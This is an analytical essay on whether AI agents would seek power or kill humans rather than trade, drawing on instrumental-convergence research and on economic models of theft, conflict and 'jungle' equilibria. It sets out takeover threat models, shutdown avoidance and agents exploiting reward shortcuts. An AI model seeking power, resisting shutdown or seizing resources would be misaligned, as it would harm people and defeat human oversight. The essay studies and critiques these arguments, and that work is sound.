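The figure of one half does not account for what the agent could build with the goods. Suppose all the goods would let it build any of ten worlds without people, and half the goods would let it build any of five worlds with people. Its favourite would then be a world without people in two-thirds of the possible rankings of those fifteen worlds. But an agent that could take all the goods and leave people alive would have more worlds to choose from than one that had to kill them. Counting options therefore supports "taking their stuff" much more strongly than "killing everybody".

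### Agents with random goals

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) tried to preserve what is right in the thesis without relying on rewards or a particular environment. His agents move through a decision tree, where some branches depend on their choices and others on chance, until they reach a final outcome. They maximise expected utility, and their utility functions are random. No outcome is more likely than another to get a given utility, no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly cares about something.

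Tarsney calls a goal *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option that serves it as the alternative, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent is almost certain to. An agent's power is the range of probabilities it can give to outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, preferring it is strictly convergent. If the first position extends the range in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the preference is absolutely convergent, and an agent will take at least a small risk to reach that position.

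Real choices seldom look like this, because most acts close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney therefore also compares positions after relabelling their outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do. On this comparison, a wider choice does not always attract more agents. Suppose one path gives a 1/2 chance of A, 1/3 of B and 1/6 of C. The other path offers a choice of two gambles. One gives a 1/3 chance of A, 1/2 of B and 1/6 of C, and the other gives a 1/6 chance of A, 2/3 of B and 1/6 of C. The second path offers more choice, but agents that prefer A to B take the first path, agents that prefer B to A take the second, and the two kinds are equally common.

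Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will do. In an example with four possible outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out an outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one should rule out the bad one, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome should raise its chance, since 1/2 beats 1/3. Which option gives more power therefore depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please. Whether to kill one's neighbours could well be such a choice, if killing them removes a danger and working with them makes some desired outcome more likely.

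Agents' behaviour is easier to predict when they are near *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any agent, and one that comes close is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that most agents with a good chance of near-absolute power will find it tempting, unless they expect to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. Hudson's model fits this case, because its AI is unopposed and always succeeds. In a world of many competing agents, like the present one, the thesis may be of little use for predicting what they will do. Even an agent with absolute power can choose a world in which everybody else is alive.

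An agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so meek that any of them could get any topping by asking for it. Each has absolute power over the order. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and will not give way. Tarsney leaves open when disempowering others becomes a convergent goal.

Gallow finds less convergence than this. He assumes that an agent's desires for different worlds are random and independent, with the same average. If the desires also follow a bell curve, an agent facing a one-off decision with three or more acts is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The bias is mild. In his illustration, the agent chooses the three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Killing everyone might make the future more predictable, but the attempt could leave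 a lot to chance because its outcome depends on how people respond.

When one decision leads to another, an agent has two more biases. It is more likely to keep its desires than to change them, at least in simple cases. Suppose it will later choose between two prizes, and new desires would make it pick the first. If it keeps its present desires, it can have whichever prize it now likes better. It is also biased towards acts that lead to more choices. If someone offers it a different one of ten prizes each day, and the game ends when it takes one, it will usually decline the first, because its favourite is probably among the other nine.

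But a bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow imagines a game in which an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it lives, face the same choice again. Roulette leads to more choices, so a random agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play, despite a one-in-six chance of dying each time. Anyone who infers a drive to survive from a preference for options is therefore making an assumption about the situations agents will face.

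### Useful, pursued, pursued at any cost

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that writers on AI risk run three claims together:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as money or power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
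- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Goal Realization is the easiest claim to defend, but an argument for existential risk needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad says the money from robbing a bank would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob one even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, Gallow says being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he won't try to become one because he would rather have the time it would take.

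One of Thorstad's three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorem as support for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that the theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown. If an AI were already trying to disempower humanity, the theorem would explain why people could not simply turn it off, but it does not explain why the AI would try. This is a fair criticism of how others use the theorem, but less fair to Turner and colleagues, who present the step to seizing resources as a conjecture.

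His next objection is that the count depends on how the model divides the world into states. Suppose the single shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, which an agent can enter but never leave, and where it can move among many harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the rest of the world has two, the agent's favourite state is in Dreamland in ten out of twelve rankings. Then either most AIs would choose to go to Dreamland, which would be an easy solution to the problem, or a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown. The example with 81 states has the same difficulty, which is the most serious objection to any claim about "most" utility functions.

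Thorstad also argues that an agent acts on the values it has, whatever the shuffled versions would favour. If Thorstad gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100, swapping the numbers would make him rob her. But his upbringing and capacity for moral learning made the swapped values very unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of shuffled versions that favour a crime, but has almost no effect on how likely he is to commit one. The same might be true of an AI with some ability to learn values and reasonably good training.

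### The best replies

Defenders of the thesis can answer the bank example by raising the stakes. In *Instrumental pressure*, Yudkowsky (2015) imagines an AI that wants paperclips but loses utility for killing humans. The penalty counts against turning people into paperclips, but the AI still has a reason to do it. Whether the penalty is large enough depends on what the AI stands to gain, as in the model of regions, where a little concern for the humans' row was not enough to protect it. Similarly, someone who values honesty too much to rob a bank for a million dollars might still do it for control of the world. Turner reports a related result in his thesis, that a larger share of goals lead an agent to seek power when more power is at stake.

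This reply works against small penalties, but not against an agent that will not kill whatever it stands to gain, or one that places very little value on a world without people, however many paperclips are in it. Tarsney notes that allowing for such aversions would rule out absolute convergence. He suspects that the weaker forms would still hold, because an agent with unknown desires is as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it. He also notes that the exact share may not matter much for safety, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligence seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

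The strongest reply to Thorstad's point about luck appears in a comment on a later post by Turner, *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. The comment uses the analogy of two containers of gas joined by an open door. Closing the door will not trap nearly all the gas on one side, and the best simple explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles put it there. That explanation holds even though a clever device could in principle open and shut the door fast enough to let particles through in only one direction. Likewise, if nearly all ways of carrying out some great task would kill humanity, that could be a good first explanation of why a particular AI would do so, even though a different AI would not.

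Turner's post has the best answer from the other side. In response to the claim that convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans, he argues that no such fact can predict behaviour by itself. The world determines how much success an agent must give up to act safely, but whether the agent gives it up depends on how it chooses among plans. An AI averse to lying will choose a different plan from one that hates people, even if both have the same plans available. Developers also train AIs towards goals they want rather than picking goals at random, and a training process that works even moderately well is more like the device at the door than a person closing it blindly. The commenter agreed that AI might not be like the gas, and thought the arguments so far had not settled the question.

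## Why standard market models contain no violence

Hudson's remaining claim is that agents in most economic models refrain from killing and robbing only because the models do not allow it. This is correct for the standard market model. Ann, who starts with 8 eggs and 2 loaves, would rather have all 10 eggs and all 10 loaves than the 5 of each she gets by trading with Ben. Her utility function includes no aversion to killing or robbing him, so only one line of the model, the *budget constraint*, stops her.

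### The budget constraint

The budget constraint lets each agent have only what its endowment would pay for. At a price of one egg per loaf, Ann's endowment is worth 10 eggs. She can have 5 eggs and 5 loaves, which cost 10 eggs, but not all the eggs and bread, which would cost 20, however much she wants them. Hudson's kill switch adds the other consumers' wealth to the AI's budget and changes nothing else about the AI, and this is enough to make it kill instead of trade.

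The constraint also counts everything Ann started with, so it assumes that nobody robbed her before the market opened and that she spent none of her eggs on a lock. Together, these make up the assumption of secure property rights. According to Holcombe, market analysis usually assumes that property rights are well defined and effectively enforced, so people exchange things only when each values what they get more than what they give up.

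Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, use the economist Harold Demsetz's word "Nirvana" for a world of perfect and costless enforcement. They complain that economists rarely acknowledge, even to themselves, that they are assuming such a world. They also find it odd to combine this assumption with the assumption that people are self-interested, since a self-interested person would often steal if given the chance.

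### Why the efficiency theorem needs consent

According to the first welfare theorem, the best-known result about this model, every market equilibrium is Pareto efficient. To see why, suppose that some other division of the food made Ann better off and left Ben no worse off. Ann's new basket would have to cost more than 10 eggs, since otherwise she would have bought it already. Ben's would have to cost at least 10, since otherwise he could have bought it and spent what was left on more food. Together, the two baskets would cost more than 20 eggs. But all the food in the economy costs exactly 20, so no such division exists.

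The step about Ann works only if price alone keeps her from a better basket, and the last step works only if all the food is available to eat. Both conditions hold when exchange is voluntary. Ann and Ben can each refuse a trade, so neither ends up below the utility of 16 they started with. Because neither can take anything by force, neither has a reason to use food for attack or defence.

Theft need not be inefficient, since an outcome in which Ann has everything is Pareto efficient as well. The waste comes from the effort people put into taking things and guarding them. Suppose Ann and Ben each feed an egg and a loaf to a dog that would rob the neighbour if the neighbour had no dog. Since both have dogs, nobody steals anything. Ann now has 7 eggs and 1 loaf, Ben has 1 egg and 7 loaves, and after trading 3 for 3 they have 4 of each. Each has a utility of 16, the same as with no dogs and no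 trade, so feeding the dogs has used up all the gains from trade. Both would be better off if neither kept a dog, but neither dares to be the first to get rid of theirs.

### From Edgeworth's "war" to Marshall's index

The economists who first built such models knew that they were leaving violence out. Francis Edgeworth's *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) starts from the principle that every agent acts only from self-interest. An agent can act with the consent of the other people affected, which Edgeworth called "contract", or without it, which he called "war". His examples of war include a general making military moves and a dealer who cuts prices without a rival's consent. Later economists kept price cutting in their models but left out military force.

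Edgeworth himself dropped the general within a few pages. For two people exchanging two goods, he stipulates that the quantities change only by consent "(not *e.g.* by violence)". He defined the *contract curve* as the set of divisions from which no further change would benefit both sides. With Ann and Ben's tastes, it consists of every division that gives each of them as many eggs as loaves, from Ann having nothing to Ann having 10 of each. Requiring consent rules out all but the divisions that give Ann between 4 and 6 of each, because outside that range one of them would do better to refuse to trade.

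Edgeworth argued that two people on their own might settle anywhere in the range, and that competition among a very large number of traders would narrow it to a single point, which here is 5 of each. If violence were possible, the outcome could lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and economists would need a theory of who is stronger.

Vilfredo Pareto's *Manual of Political Economy* (1906) similarly divides people's efforts between producing or transforming goods and *appropriation*, which means taking goods from others. Appropriation is narrower than Edgeworth's "war", since a dealer who cuts prices takes no one's goods.

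Neither distinction entered mainstream economics. Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, long the leading textbook in English, defined the subject as a study of mankind "in the ordinary business of life". Jack Hirshleifer points out in *The Dark Side of the Force* (2001) that the words "crime", "war" and "politics" do not appear in the index of Marshall's book. Marshall knew of Edgeworth's book, since he reviewed it in *The Academy* in June 1881.

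An index is weak evidence about a book of that size, but Hirshleifer also argued more broadly that economics had narrowed. Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* has dozens of references to war and perhaps hundreds to political quarrels, exploitative taxes and the like, although Smith never developed a systematic theory of them. Karl Marx put struggle at the centre of his work, but he was outside the main tradition.

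The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo tried to bring appropriation back in 1954, with *A Study in the Theory of Economic Evolution*. He wanted to know why some regions of the world are so much poorer than others. According to the University of Oslo's *Main research areas*, he rejected explanations based on natural resources or skill because they partly assume what they set out to explain. He looked for a model in which countries develop differently even though people behave in roughly the same way everywhere. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, believe he was the first economist to model the choice between production and appropriation, and to do so for a whole economy at once. They add that this work had "no discernible impact", unlike his work on statistical methods.

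Economists did not ignore the book. Hoover (2012), in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*, counted references to Haavelmo in economics journals and found that the 1954 book was well cited, though less so than his main statistical works. But a citation to the book need not be to its model of appropriation, so Hoover's count is compatible with what Garfinkel and Skaperdas say. In Oslo, Moene (2012) later drew on the book in *Dissimilarities in Economic Evolution* for a growth model that includes "grabbing", in which small differences in resources and institutions can lead to large gaps between similar countries.

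In 1993, as president of the Western Economic Association, Hirshleifer told its members that their profession took too benign a view of human affairs. He compared writing about self-interest without crime, war and politics to telling the story of Luke Skywalker without Darth Vader. Robbers and rustlers are also trying to make a living, and he thought the usual concepts of economics, such as scarcity, rational choice and equilibrium, apply to them just as well as to shopkeepers.

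When he introduced the address for a 2001 collection, he conceded that economists had paid some attention to crime, lawsuits, strikes and the politics of redistribution. He also listed models of theft going back to 1974, when Winston Bush and Lawrence Mayer described an equilibrium among people who steal from one another. His complaint, which is milder than Hudson's and easier to defend, was that economists had never made these studies part of their central theory.

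### In defence of leaving violence out

One good reply from economists is that a model is supposed to isolate a single mechanism. Anyone who wants to understand how prices match Ann's spare eggs with Ben's spare bread will learn more from a model that leaves out theft. This is fair as long as people use the model only for questions whose answers don't depend on what it omits. Whether a powerful agent would rather trade with its neighbours or kill them does depend on what the model omits. The model assumes peace, so its peaceful outcome is not evidence that a superintelligence would be peaceful.

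Another reply is that crime and war have their own models. *War and Conflict in Economics* reviews the main models of war and finds that their predictions are broadly consistent with one another. Laboratory and field data confirm the basic predictions in many cases, but also raise important difficulties. So Hudson is right about the textbook model, but economists who want a model that includes violence can use an existing one. Hirshleifer answered that the separation itself does harm, comparing it to a world in which the economics of international trade, public finance and labour had each developed without a shared theory of production and exchange.

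The best reply is that the law makes theft unprofitable for most people, so a model in which nobody steals describes their behaviour well enough. Gary Becker gave economists the standard way of working this out in 1968. A thief who cares only about average gains will steal if

gain from the theft > chance of punishment × size of the penalty

Suppose a burglary would bring in £1,000, and the burglar dislikes the penalty as much as losing £8,000. If the chance of punishment is 0.2, the expected penalty is £1,600, so the burglar stays at home. If the chance is 0.1, the expected penalty is £800, so the burglary is worthwhile. The break-even chance is one in eight. Making a caught burglar return the loot changes little. The expected gain falls to £800 when the chance is 0.2 and £900 when it is 0.1, so burglary is still unprofitable at the higher chance and profitable at the lower one.

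The law deters people more effectively when they are cautious. Suppose a man has £10,000 and his utility is the square root of his wealth. If he stays honest, his utility is 100. If he steals, he has a 10% chance of being punished and ending up with £3,000, and otherwise he ends up with £11,000. His expected utility from stealing is about 99.9, so he narrowly prefers to stay honest, but the same odds would tempt a less cautious man.

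If calculations like these show that most people would be worse off stealing, then the absence of theft is a result that economists worked out before writing down the market model. This answers Hudson, but only for agents who would be worse off stealing.

The penalty needed to deter a theft rises as the chance of punishment falls. For a theft of £1,000, the penalty must exceed £100,000 if the chance is one in a hundred, and £1 million if it is one in a thousand. If the chance is zero, no penalty is large enough.

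The penalty also has to harm the offender enough to deter him. A fine of £8,000 does little to deter someone who owns £500. With the loot, he has at most £1,500 to lose, so even at a 0.2 chance of punishment the expected fine is at most £300. Courts can send him to prison instead, but prison deters only people who mind being there and whom the police are able to lock up.

Some agents are too powerful or too well hidden for the law to catch them, punish them, or both. A government that invades its neighbour usually faces no court with the power to punish it, and a warlord may be stronger than the local police. In Hudson's scenario, the AI kills everyone who could have punished it, so its chance of punishment is zero. Becker's calculation therefore justifies leaving theft out of a model of shoppers and shopkeepers, but not out of a model of agents like these.

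Even for shoppers and shopkeepers, the calculation explains only why people might not steal, not why security should be free. To punish one burglar in five, a country needs police, courts and prisons. California budgeted $14.75 billion for prisons and rehabilitation in 2023–24, about 65% of what the state spent on higher education.

Ownership itself is expensive to define. Skaperdas and Vaidya list what a country needs for secure property in land, which is easier to measure and record than most assets: a legislature to write the laws, an agency to keep the titles, courts and police, trained surveyors, lawyers and judges, colleges to train them, and a general belief that almost nobody involved takes bribes. Britain took centuries to build such a system. In the seventeenth and even the eighteenth century, much of its land was almost impossible to sell or mortgage, because even distant cousins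 could have a right to some of the crops or income.

### What conflict costs

If security were cheap, economists could ignore its cost. Skaperdas and Vaidya test this by comparing the cost of conflict with costs that economists take seriously. For example, a tax on bread prevents some sales that would have benefited both buyer and seller. Economists call the lost benefit a *deadweight cost* and teach it in introductory courses. Tariffs have a similar cost. The table compares estimates of these costs with some of the estimates that Skaperdas and Vaidya collect for conflict.

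| Cost | Kind | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| Trade restrictions | Textbook deadweight cost | 0.01–0.2% of GDP |
| Taxation | Textbook deadweight cost | 0.5–2.48% of GDP |
| World military spending, 2023 | Violence or preparation for it | About 2.3% of world GDP |
| Iraq and Afghanistan wars, cost to the United States | Violence | 1.25–2% of GDP a year |
| All armed conflict, average over many countries and thirty years | Violence | 8% of consumption |
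| Growth of the mafia in two regions of southern Italy | Violence and extortion | 16% of GDP per head |
| Civil war, over ten years | Violence | About 20% of GDP |
| Persuasion of all kinds, United States, 2012 | Non-violent | As much as 30% of GDP |

Skaperdas and Vaidya calculated the yearly cost of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan by applying a 5% interest rate to the original estimate of $4 trillion to $6 trillion in total, or between a quarter and 40% of one year's American GDP. The figure covers only what the wars cost the United States and leaves out the losses of the Iraqis and Afghans.

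Skaperdas and Vaidya conclude that conflict costs far more than taxes and tariffs "by any measure". The estimates support this for countries with civil wars or powerful mafias. In many poor countries, the estimated cost of conflict is about half of all consumption.

The case is less clear for a rich country at peace. The highest estimate of the cost of taxation, 2.48% of GDP, is slightly above the world's average military spending, although later research suggests a much lower cost. Skaperdas and Vaidya claim only that the costs of conflict are "comparable to or exceeding" the traditional ones in the abstract of a version published by the research network CESifo, and this weaker claim fits the evidence better.

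The comparison also mixes two kinds of cost. Military spending is everything a country pays for its forces, while a deadweight cost excludes the tax money itself, which the government can still spend on schools and roads. Counting most military spending as a loss may be reasonable for the world as a whole, because armies largely cancel one another out, as Ann's and Ben's dogs did. But an army that prevents an invasion is worth having for the country it protects.

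The largest figure in the table is for non-violent conflict. Skaperdas and Vaidya define conflict as any contest in which each side's spending works against the other's, so they include lawsuits, lobbying, political campaigns and marketing. If two companies in a lawsuit both double their legal budgets, the judge may well reach the same verdict. By an older estimate, spending on contests over existing wealth, both violent and non-violent, was about a quarter of American output in 1985.

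But lawyers and advertisers also inform buyers, help courts discover the truth, and enforce property rights. Skaperdas and Vaidya admit that these benefits are very hard to estimate, so they say little about whether non-violent conflict makes society worse off. The 30% therefore measures the size of the activity rather than the loss to society.

Lawsuits aren't good evidence for Hudson's claim either. A company that sues a competitor wants the competitor's money and depends on the state to collect it, so lawsuits presuppose a good deal of security. The relevant figures are those for violence, which show that property isn't safe and costs money to protect, but not that attackers gain. Destruction on this scale can be one reason an attack isn't worth the risk.

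### When one assumption fails

Skaperdas and Vaidya also make a theoretical argument that does not depend on the exact figures. An economy is fully efficient only if a long list of conditions holds. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956 that when one condition fails and nobody can repair it, satisfying all the others is not generally the next best option and may make matters worse. This result is called the *theory of the second best*. If property is insecure, following advice from a model that assumes secure property can therefore make the economy less efficient.

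Skaperdas and Vaidya illustrate this with a small country with two rival groups. Land yields oil, and each unit of labour makes either one unit of butter or one gun. Part of the land is contested, and the groups divide it in proportion to their guns. This rule is a simple contest function, a formula that turns spending on arms into shares of a prize. Each group makes guns until one more would win it land worth less than the butter it would give up. Together, the groups spend half the value of the contested land on guns.

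Suppose the country has 100 units of land, half of them contested, and 100 units of labour. Let its welfare be the square root of the product of oil and butter. Without foreign trade, the price of a unit of oil settles at 0.8 units of butter. The contested land is then worth 40 units of butter, so the groups make 20 guns. That leaves 100 units of oil and 80 of butter, and welfare is about 89.4.

Now the country opens its borders, and the world price of oil is 1. The contested land is worth 50, so the groups make 25 guns and only 75 units of butter. The country sells 12.5 units of oil abroad and ends up with 87.5 of each good, so its welfare is 87.5. Free trade has made it worse off because oil is now more valuable, so the groups make more guns to fight over it, and the loss from the extra guns exceeds the gains from trade. If the groups had stayed at 20 guns, the country would have had 90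 of each good and gained slightly from trade. Trade leaves the country worse off at any world price between 0.8 and about 2.2. Above that range, the gains from trade outweigh the loss from the extra guns. Below it, the country imports oil and gains both from trade and from making fewer guns, because cheaper oil makes the land less worth fighting for.

In the same model with secure land, trade never makes such a country worse off. The country might also trade in the opposite direction. Without guns, it would have 100 units of each good and a domestic oil price of 1, so it would import oil at a world price of 0.9. With half its land contested, its domestic price is 0.8, so it exports oil.

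There is some evidence that valuable oil encourages fighting. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite a study of Colombia which found that a 137% rise in the price of oil between 1998 and 2005 led to an additional 14% increase in paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality.

Insecurity can also reverse the usual advice about redistribution. In the standard model, a wage subsidy funded by a tax on property owners distorts the economy. Herschel Grossman showed in 1995 that owners might want to fund one when workers could otherwise profit from stealing. The subsidy deters theft by raising the honest wage a worker gives up to spend time stealing, rather than through a penalty as in Becker's calculation. If the subsidy is cheap enough to administer, both workers and owners can gain. Grossman made a similar argument for owners giving some of their land to the poor.

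The theory of the second best gives economists reason to distrust the usual advice but nothing to replace it. Whether a country should restrict trade or subsidise wages depends on the details, and each case needs its own model. As Skaperdas and Vaidya acknowledge, monopolies, taxes and pollution break the conditions for efficiency just as insecure property does, so economists already had plenty of reasons not to apply the theorem about efficient markets too literally.

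Their oil-producing country is also much safer than Hudson's market. The two groups can fight over half the land, but neither can kill the other or seize its butter or labour.

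## A model economy in which the strong take from the weak

The two groups in the oil-producing country could fight over only half the land. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007), the economists Piccione and Rubinstein removed ownership altogether. They kept the goods and preferences of the standard market model but replaced endowments with a ranking of people by strength. In this economy, which they call the jungle, everyone knows the ranking, and a stronger person can take anything a weaker person holds. Taking uses up no resources, just as enforcing property rights uses up none in the market model.

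A *jungle equilibrium* is a division of the goods in which nobody can get a better basket by taking from a weaker person or by picking up goods that nobody holds. Piccione and Rubinstein also limit how much each person can consume, and much of the model's behaviour depends on this limit.

### Strongest first

Suppose Cara joins Ann and Ben and brings 2 eggs and 2 loaves, so there are now 12 eggs and 12 loaves. Each person's utility is still eggs times loaves, and nobody can consume more than 10 items in total. Ann is the strongest and Cara the weakest.

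We can find the equilibrium by letting them choose in order of strength. Ann picks first from all the food and takes the 10 items she likes best, 5 eggs and 5 loaves. That leaves 7 of each, and Ben also takes 5 and 5. Cara gets the last 2 eggs and 2 loaves. Ann and Ben now have all they can consume, and Cara would like more but can't take it from anyone. An equal split, with 4 of each for everyone, would not last, because Ann could consume another egg and another loaf and would take them from Ben or Cara.

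What each person brought makes no difference. If Cara were the strongest and Ben the weakest, she would have 5 of each and he would have 2.

Under the original ranking, trading in a market would leave each person with the same basket as taking does. At a price of one egg per loaf, Ann's and Ben's endowments are worth 10 eggs each and Cara's is worth 4, so Ann and Ben would each end up with 5 eggs and 5 loaves, and Cara with 2 of each. Someone who saw only the final baskets could not tell whether the three had traded or the strong had taken from the weak.

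### Existence, uniqueness and efficiency

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a jungle equilibrium always exists, since choosing in order of strength always produces one.

There may be other equilibria, because Piccione and Rubinstein's definition lets a person rob only one weaker person at a time. Suppose all three want only buttered egg sandwiches, and Ann has all the eggs, Ben all the bread and Cara all the butter. Ann gains nothing by taking only the bread or only the butter. Ben could take the butter but would still have no eggs. So nobody takes anything, and nobody can make a sandwich. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out such cases with smoothness conditions, which require, roughly, that more of any good is always worth having and that neither tastes nor limits have kinks. The equilibrium is then unique. In *No Prices No Games!* (2024), Richter and Rubinstein get a unique equilibrium without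 smoothness by letting people rob several others at once.

The equilibrium reached by choosing in order of strength is also Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. Ann has the one basket she likes best out of all the food, so any change to it would make her worse off. Ben has the one basket he likes best out of what Ann left, so if Ann's basket stays the same, any change to his would make him worse off. Cara's basket can't change either, for the same reason.

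The first welfare theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer markets to force, since the jungle is efficient too. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example in which the two systems produce the same result. A chief owns all the houses and wants only gold. The merchants have gold, and each wants one house. In a market, the richest merchant gets his favourite house, the next richest gets his favourite of the rest, and so on. If the merchants could instead seize the chief's houses, they would choose in order of strength. When the merchants rank in the same order by strength as by wealth, each gets the same house either way.

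The jungle, however, can reach far fewer efficient divisions than the market. In the market model, under suitable assumptions, a government can reach any efficient division by redistributing endowments before trade. In the jungle, three people can be ranked by strength in only six ways, and in the example these rankings lead to three divisions, depending on who is weakest. The equal split is also efficient, but no ranking produces it.

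### Is there a better argument for markets?

Rubinstein presents the model in lectures as the first class in economics at the "University of the Jungle", to make students notice what the usual first class takes for granted. He considers several arguments for markets. One is that they encourage people to produce. He answers that the jungle encourages people to become strong, which helps a society defend itself against invaders. Another is that markets avoid the waste of conflict. He answers that weak people hand over their goods without resisting when they know they would lose. Rubinstein does not recommend the jungle. He thinks our view of either system should depend on whether we approve of the wealth or strength people start with.

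His answer about production is not very convincing. The model takes strength as given, so it cannot show whether becoming strong would be worth the effort. Piccione and Rubinstein do extend the model to production, and the main theorems still hold under an extra assumption about how goods are made. But Piccione points out that strong people might choose wasteful methods. If Ann can get her bread in two ways and does not care which, she may choose the one that uses up ingredients Ben needs.

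In *The Market and the Jungle*, Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli (2026) make a better case for markets by adding money and a choice of occupation. Suppose a house is worth £100 to Ann and £300 to Ben. Ann is stronger, so in the jungle she takes it. In a market, Ben could pay her £200 for it, and both would be £100 better off. The paper's jungle has no such payments because nobody enforces contracts. With occupations held fixed, the jungle is efficient only if money cannot change hands, whereas the market gives the highest total value.

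In this model, chance decides each person's place in the ranking, and people choose their occupations before they know it. Carbajal and colleagues prove that the market does at least as well in total as the jungle if every occupation open to people in the jungle is also open to them in the market, and if no individual can move market prices, even by changing occupation. If everyone is identical, each person does at least as well in the market as in a jungle where all choose the same occupation, even without the condition on prices.

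These results give people who do not know how strong they will be a reason to prefer a market, but they give none to an agent that already knows it is the strongest, which is the case that matters for Hudson's claim. The strong in this jungle also cannot seize money. If Ann could take both the house and Ben's £200, she might not want to sell.

### Limits on consumption

The table shows what happens to the 12 eggs and 12 loaves as the limit on consumption changes.

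| Most items each person can consume | Ann gets | Ben gets | Cara gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 of each | 4 of each | 4 of each |
| 10 | 5 of each | 5 of each | 2 of each |
| 16 | 8 of each | 4 of each | nothing |
| 24 or more | 12 of each | nothing | nothing |

At a limit of 8, there is enough for everyone and strength makes no difference. At 24, the limit no longer restricts Ann and she takes everything, as the AI does in Hudson's theorem. Piccione and Rubinstein write that without limits, the equilibrium would be "uninteresting as the strongest agent gets all the resources."

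They defend the limits by arguing that people can physically consume only so much. They accept that people's desire for wealth may be unlimited, but think economists should not model it like the desire for food. People want great wealth for status or influence over others, and the standard market model also leaves out those motives.

The limits could also represent how much a person can protect, but then the equilibrium may not be efficient. With a limit of 6, each person takes 3 eggs and 3 loaves, and 3 of each are left over. This food is wasted if people are still hungry but cannot guard any more, though not if they have already eaten all they can.

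Some evidence suggests that most people's desire for money has a limit. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would need for their absolutely ideal life. Bain writes in CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that most chose $10 million or less, and that under a quarter chose the highest option, $100 billion. Economists who responded cited older American data as evidence that wants are insatiable. Naming a sum in a survey is also much easier than stopping at that sum.

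Even if the answers are accurate, limits like these would not protect the weak. In Richter and Rubinstein's example, people take slices of a pie in order of strength, each choosing the slice he likes best, until the pie runs out and the rest get nothing. If all 8 billion people each wanted $10 million, they would need $80 quadrillion, far more than all the wealth in the world. The weak are safe only if everyone stronger is satisfied before the goods run out, and one insatiable person near the top is enough to prevent that.

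Giving an AI a limited goal does not necessarily limit the resources it uses. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it might keep building computers to check, and eventually use up everything.

Limits can also fail in the opposite direction, with agents doing too little rather than too much. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave small AI agents three needs that build up over time, with a reward for relieving them. These rewards could total at most 0.75 per attempt. The agents also had a task: pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs, but in only 2 of 80 when Metoyer added an action that simply reset the needs. The best strategy was to use the reset once or twice and still finish the task, so the agents were not maximising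 their reward. A small penalty for each reset fixed the problem. The experiment is not evidence that limited agents seize resources, but it does show that a limit on reward is a poor guide to what an agent will learn to do.

Language models also have trouble with limited goals. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested them on tasks modelled on biological and economic needs, and found that they systematically fell into behaving like runaway optimisers.

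### Giving way without a fight

In the jungle, the strong can take from the weak without killing them, whereas Hudson's model combines taking and killing. Richter and Rubinstein imagine a strong man who wants a weaker man's house. When he turns up at the door, the weaker man moves out, because both know who would win a fight. The stronger man would gain nothing by killing him, because he cares only about having the house. However, a real Cara with no food would still starve.

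This peace depends on a clear ranking of strength. If a weaker person thought they could win, they might fight, and fighting would use up resources. The model also rules out alliances, so Ben and Cara cannot join forces against Ann.

It might be impossible to rank people by who can beat whom. Suppose that winning a fight takes an advantage in at least two of agility, speed and strength. Ann could then beat Ben on agility and speed, Ben could beat Cara on speed and strength, and Cara could beat Ann on agility and strength. With no limits on how much each person can consume, no division of the food would be stable, because somebody could always rob whoever had it.

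The theorems also require people to care only about their own goods, as Hudson's does. Richter and Rubinstein show why with an example of three houses in a ring. Ann and Ben each want to live in the next house clockwise from the other, but only one of them can at a time. Whoever doesn't then forces Cara, who is weaker than both, to swap houses, and this goes on for ever.

### When some goods are out of reach

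In practice, most property is only partly secure. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, Houba and Luttens (2025) model two people, the stronger of whom can force some divisions of the goods but not others. She uses force first, and then the two trade.

In their example, with Ann as the stronger and Ben as the weaker, there are 4 eggs and 4 loaves. Ann's utility is eggs times loaves. Ben's is the square root of his eggs plus the square root of his loaves, so he likes a mix but can get by on one food. Ann can force any division in which

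4 × (her eggs) + 3 × (her loaves) ≤ 16

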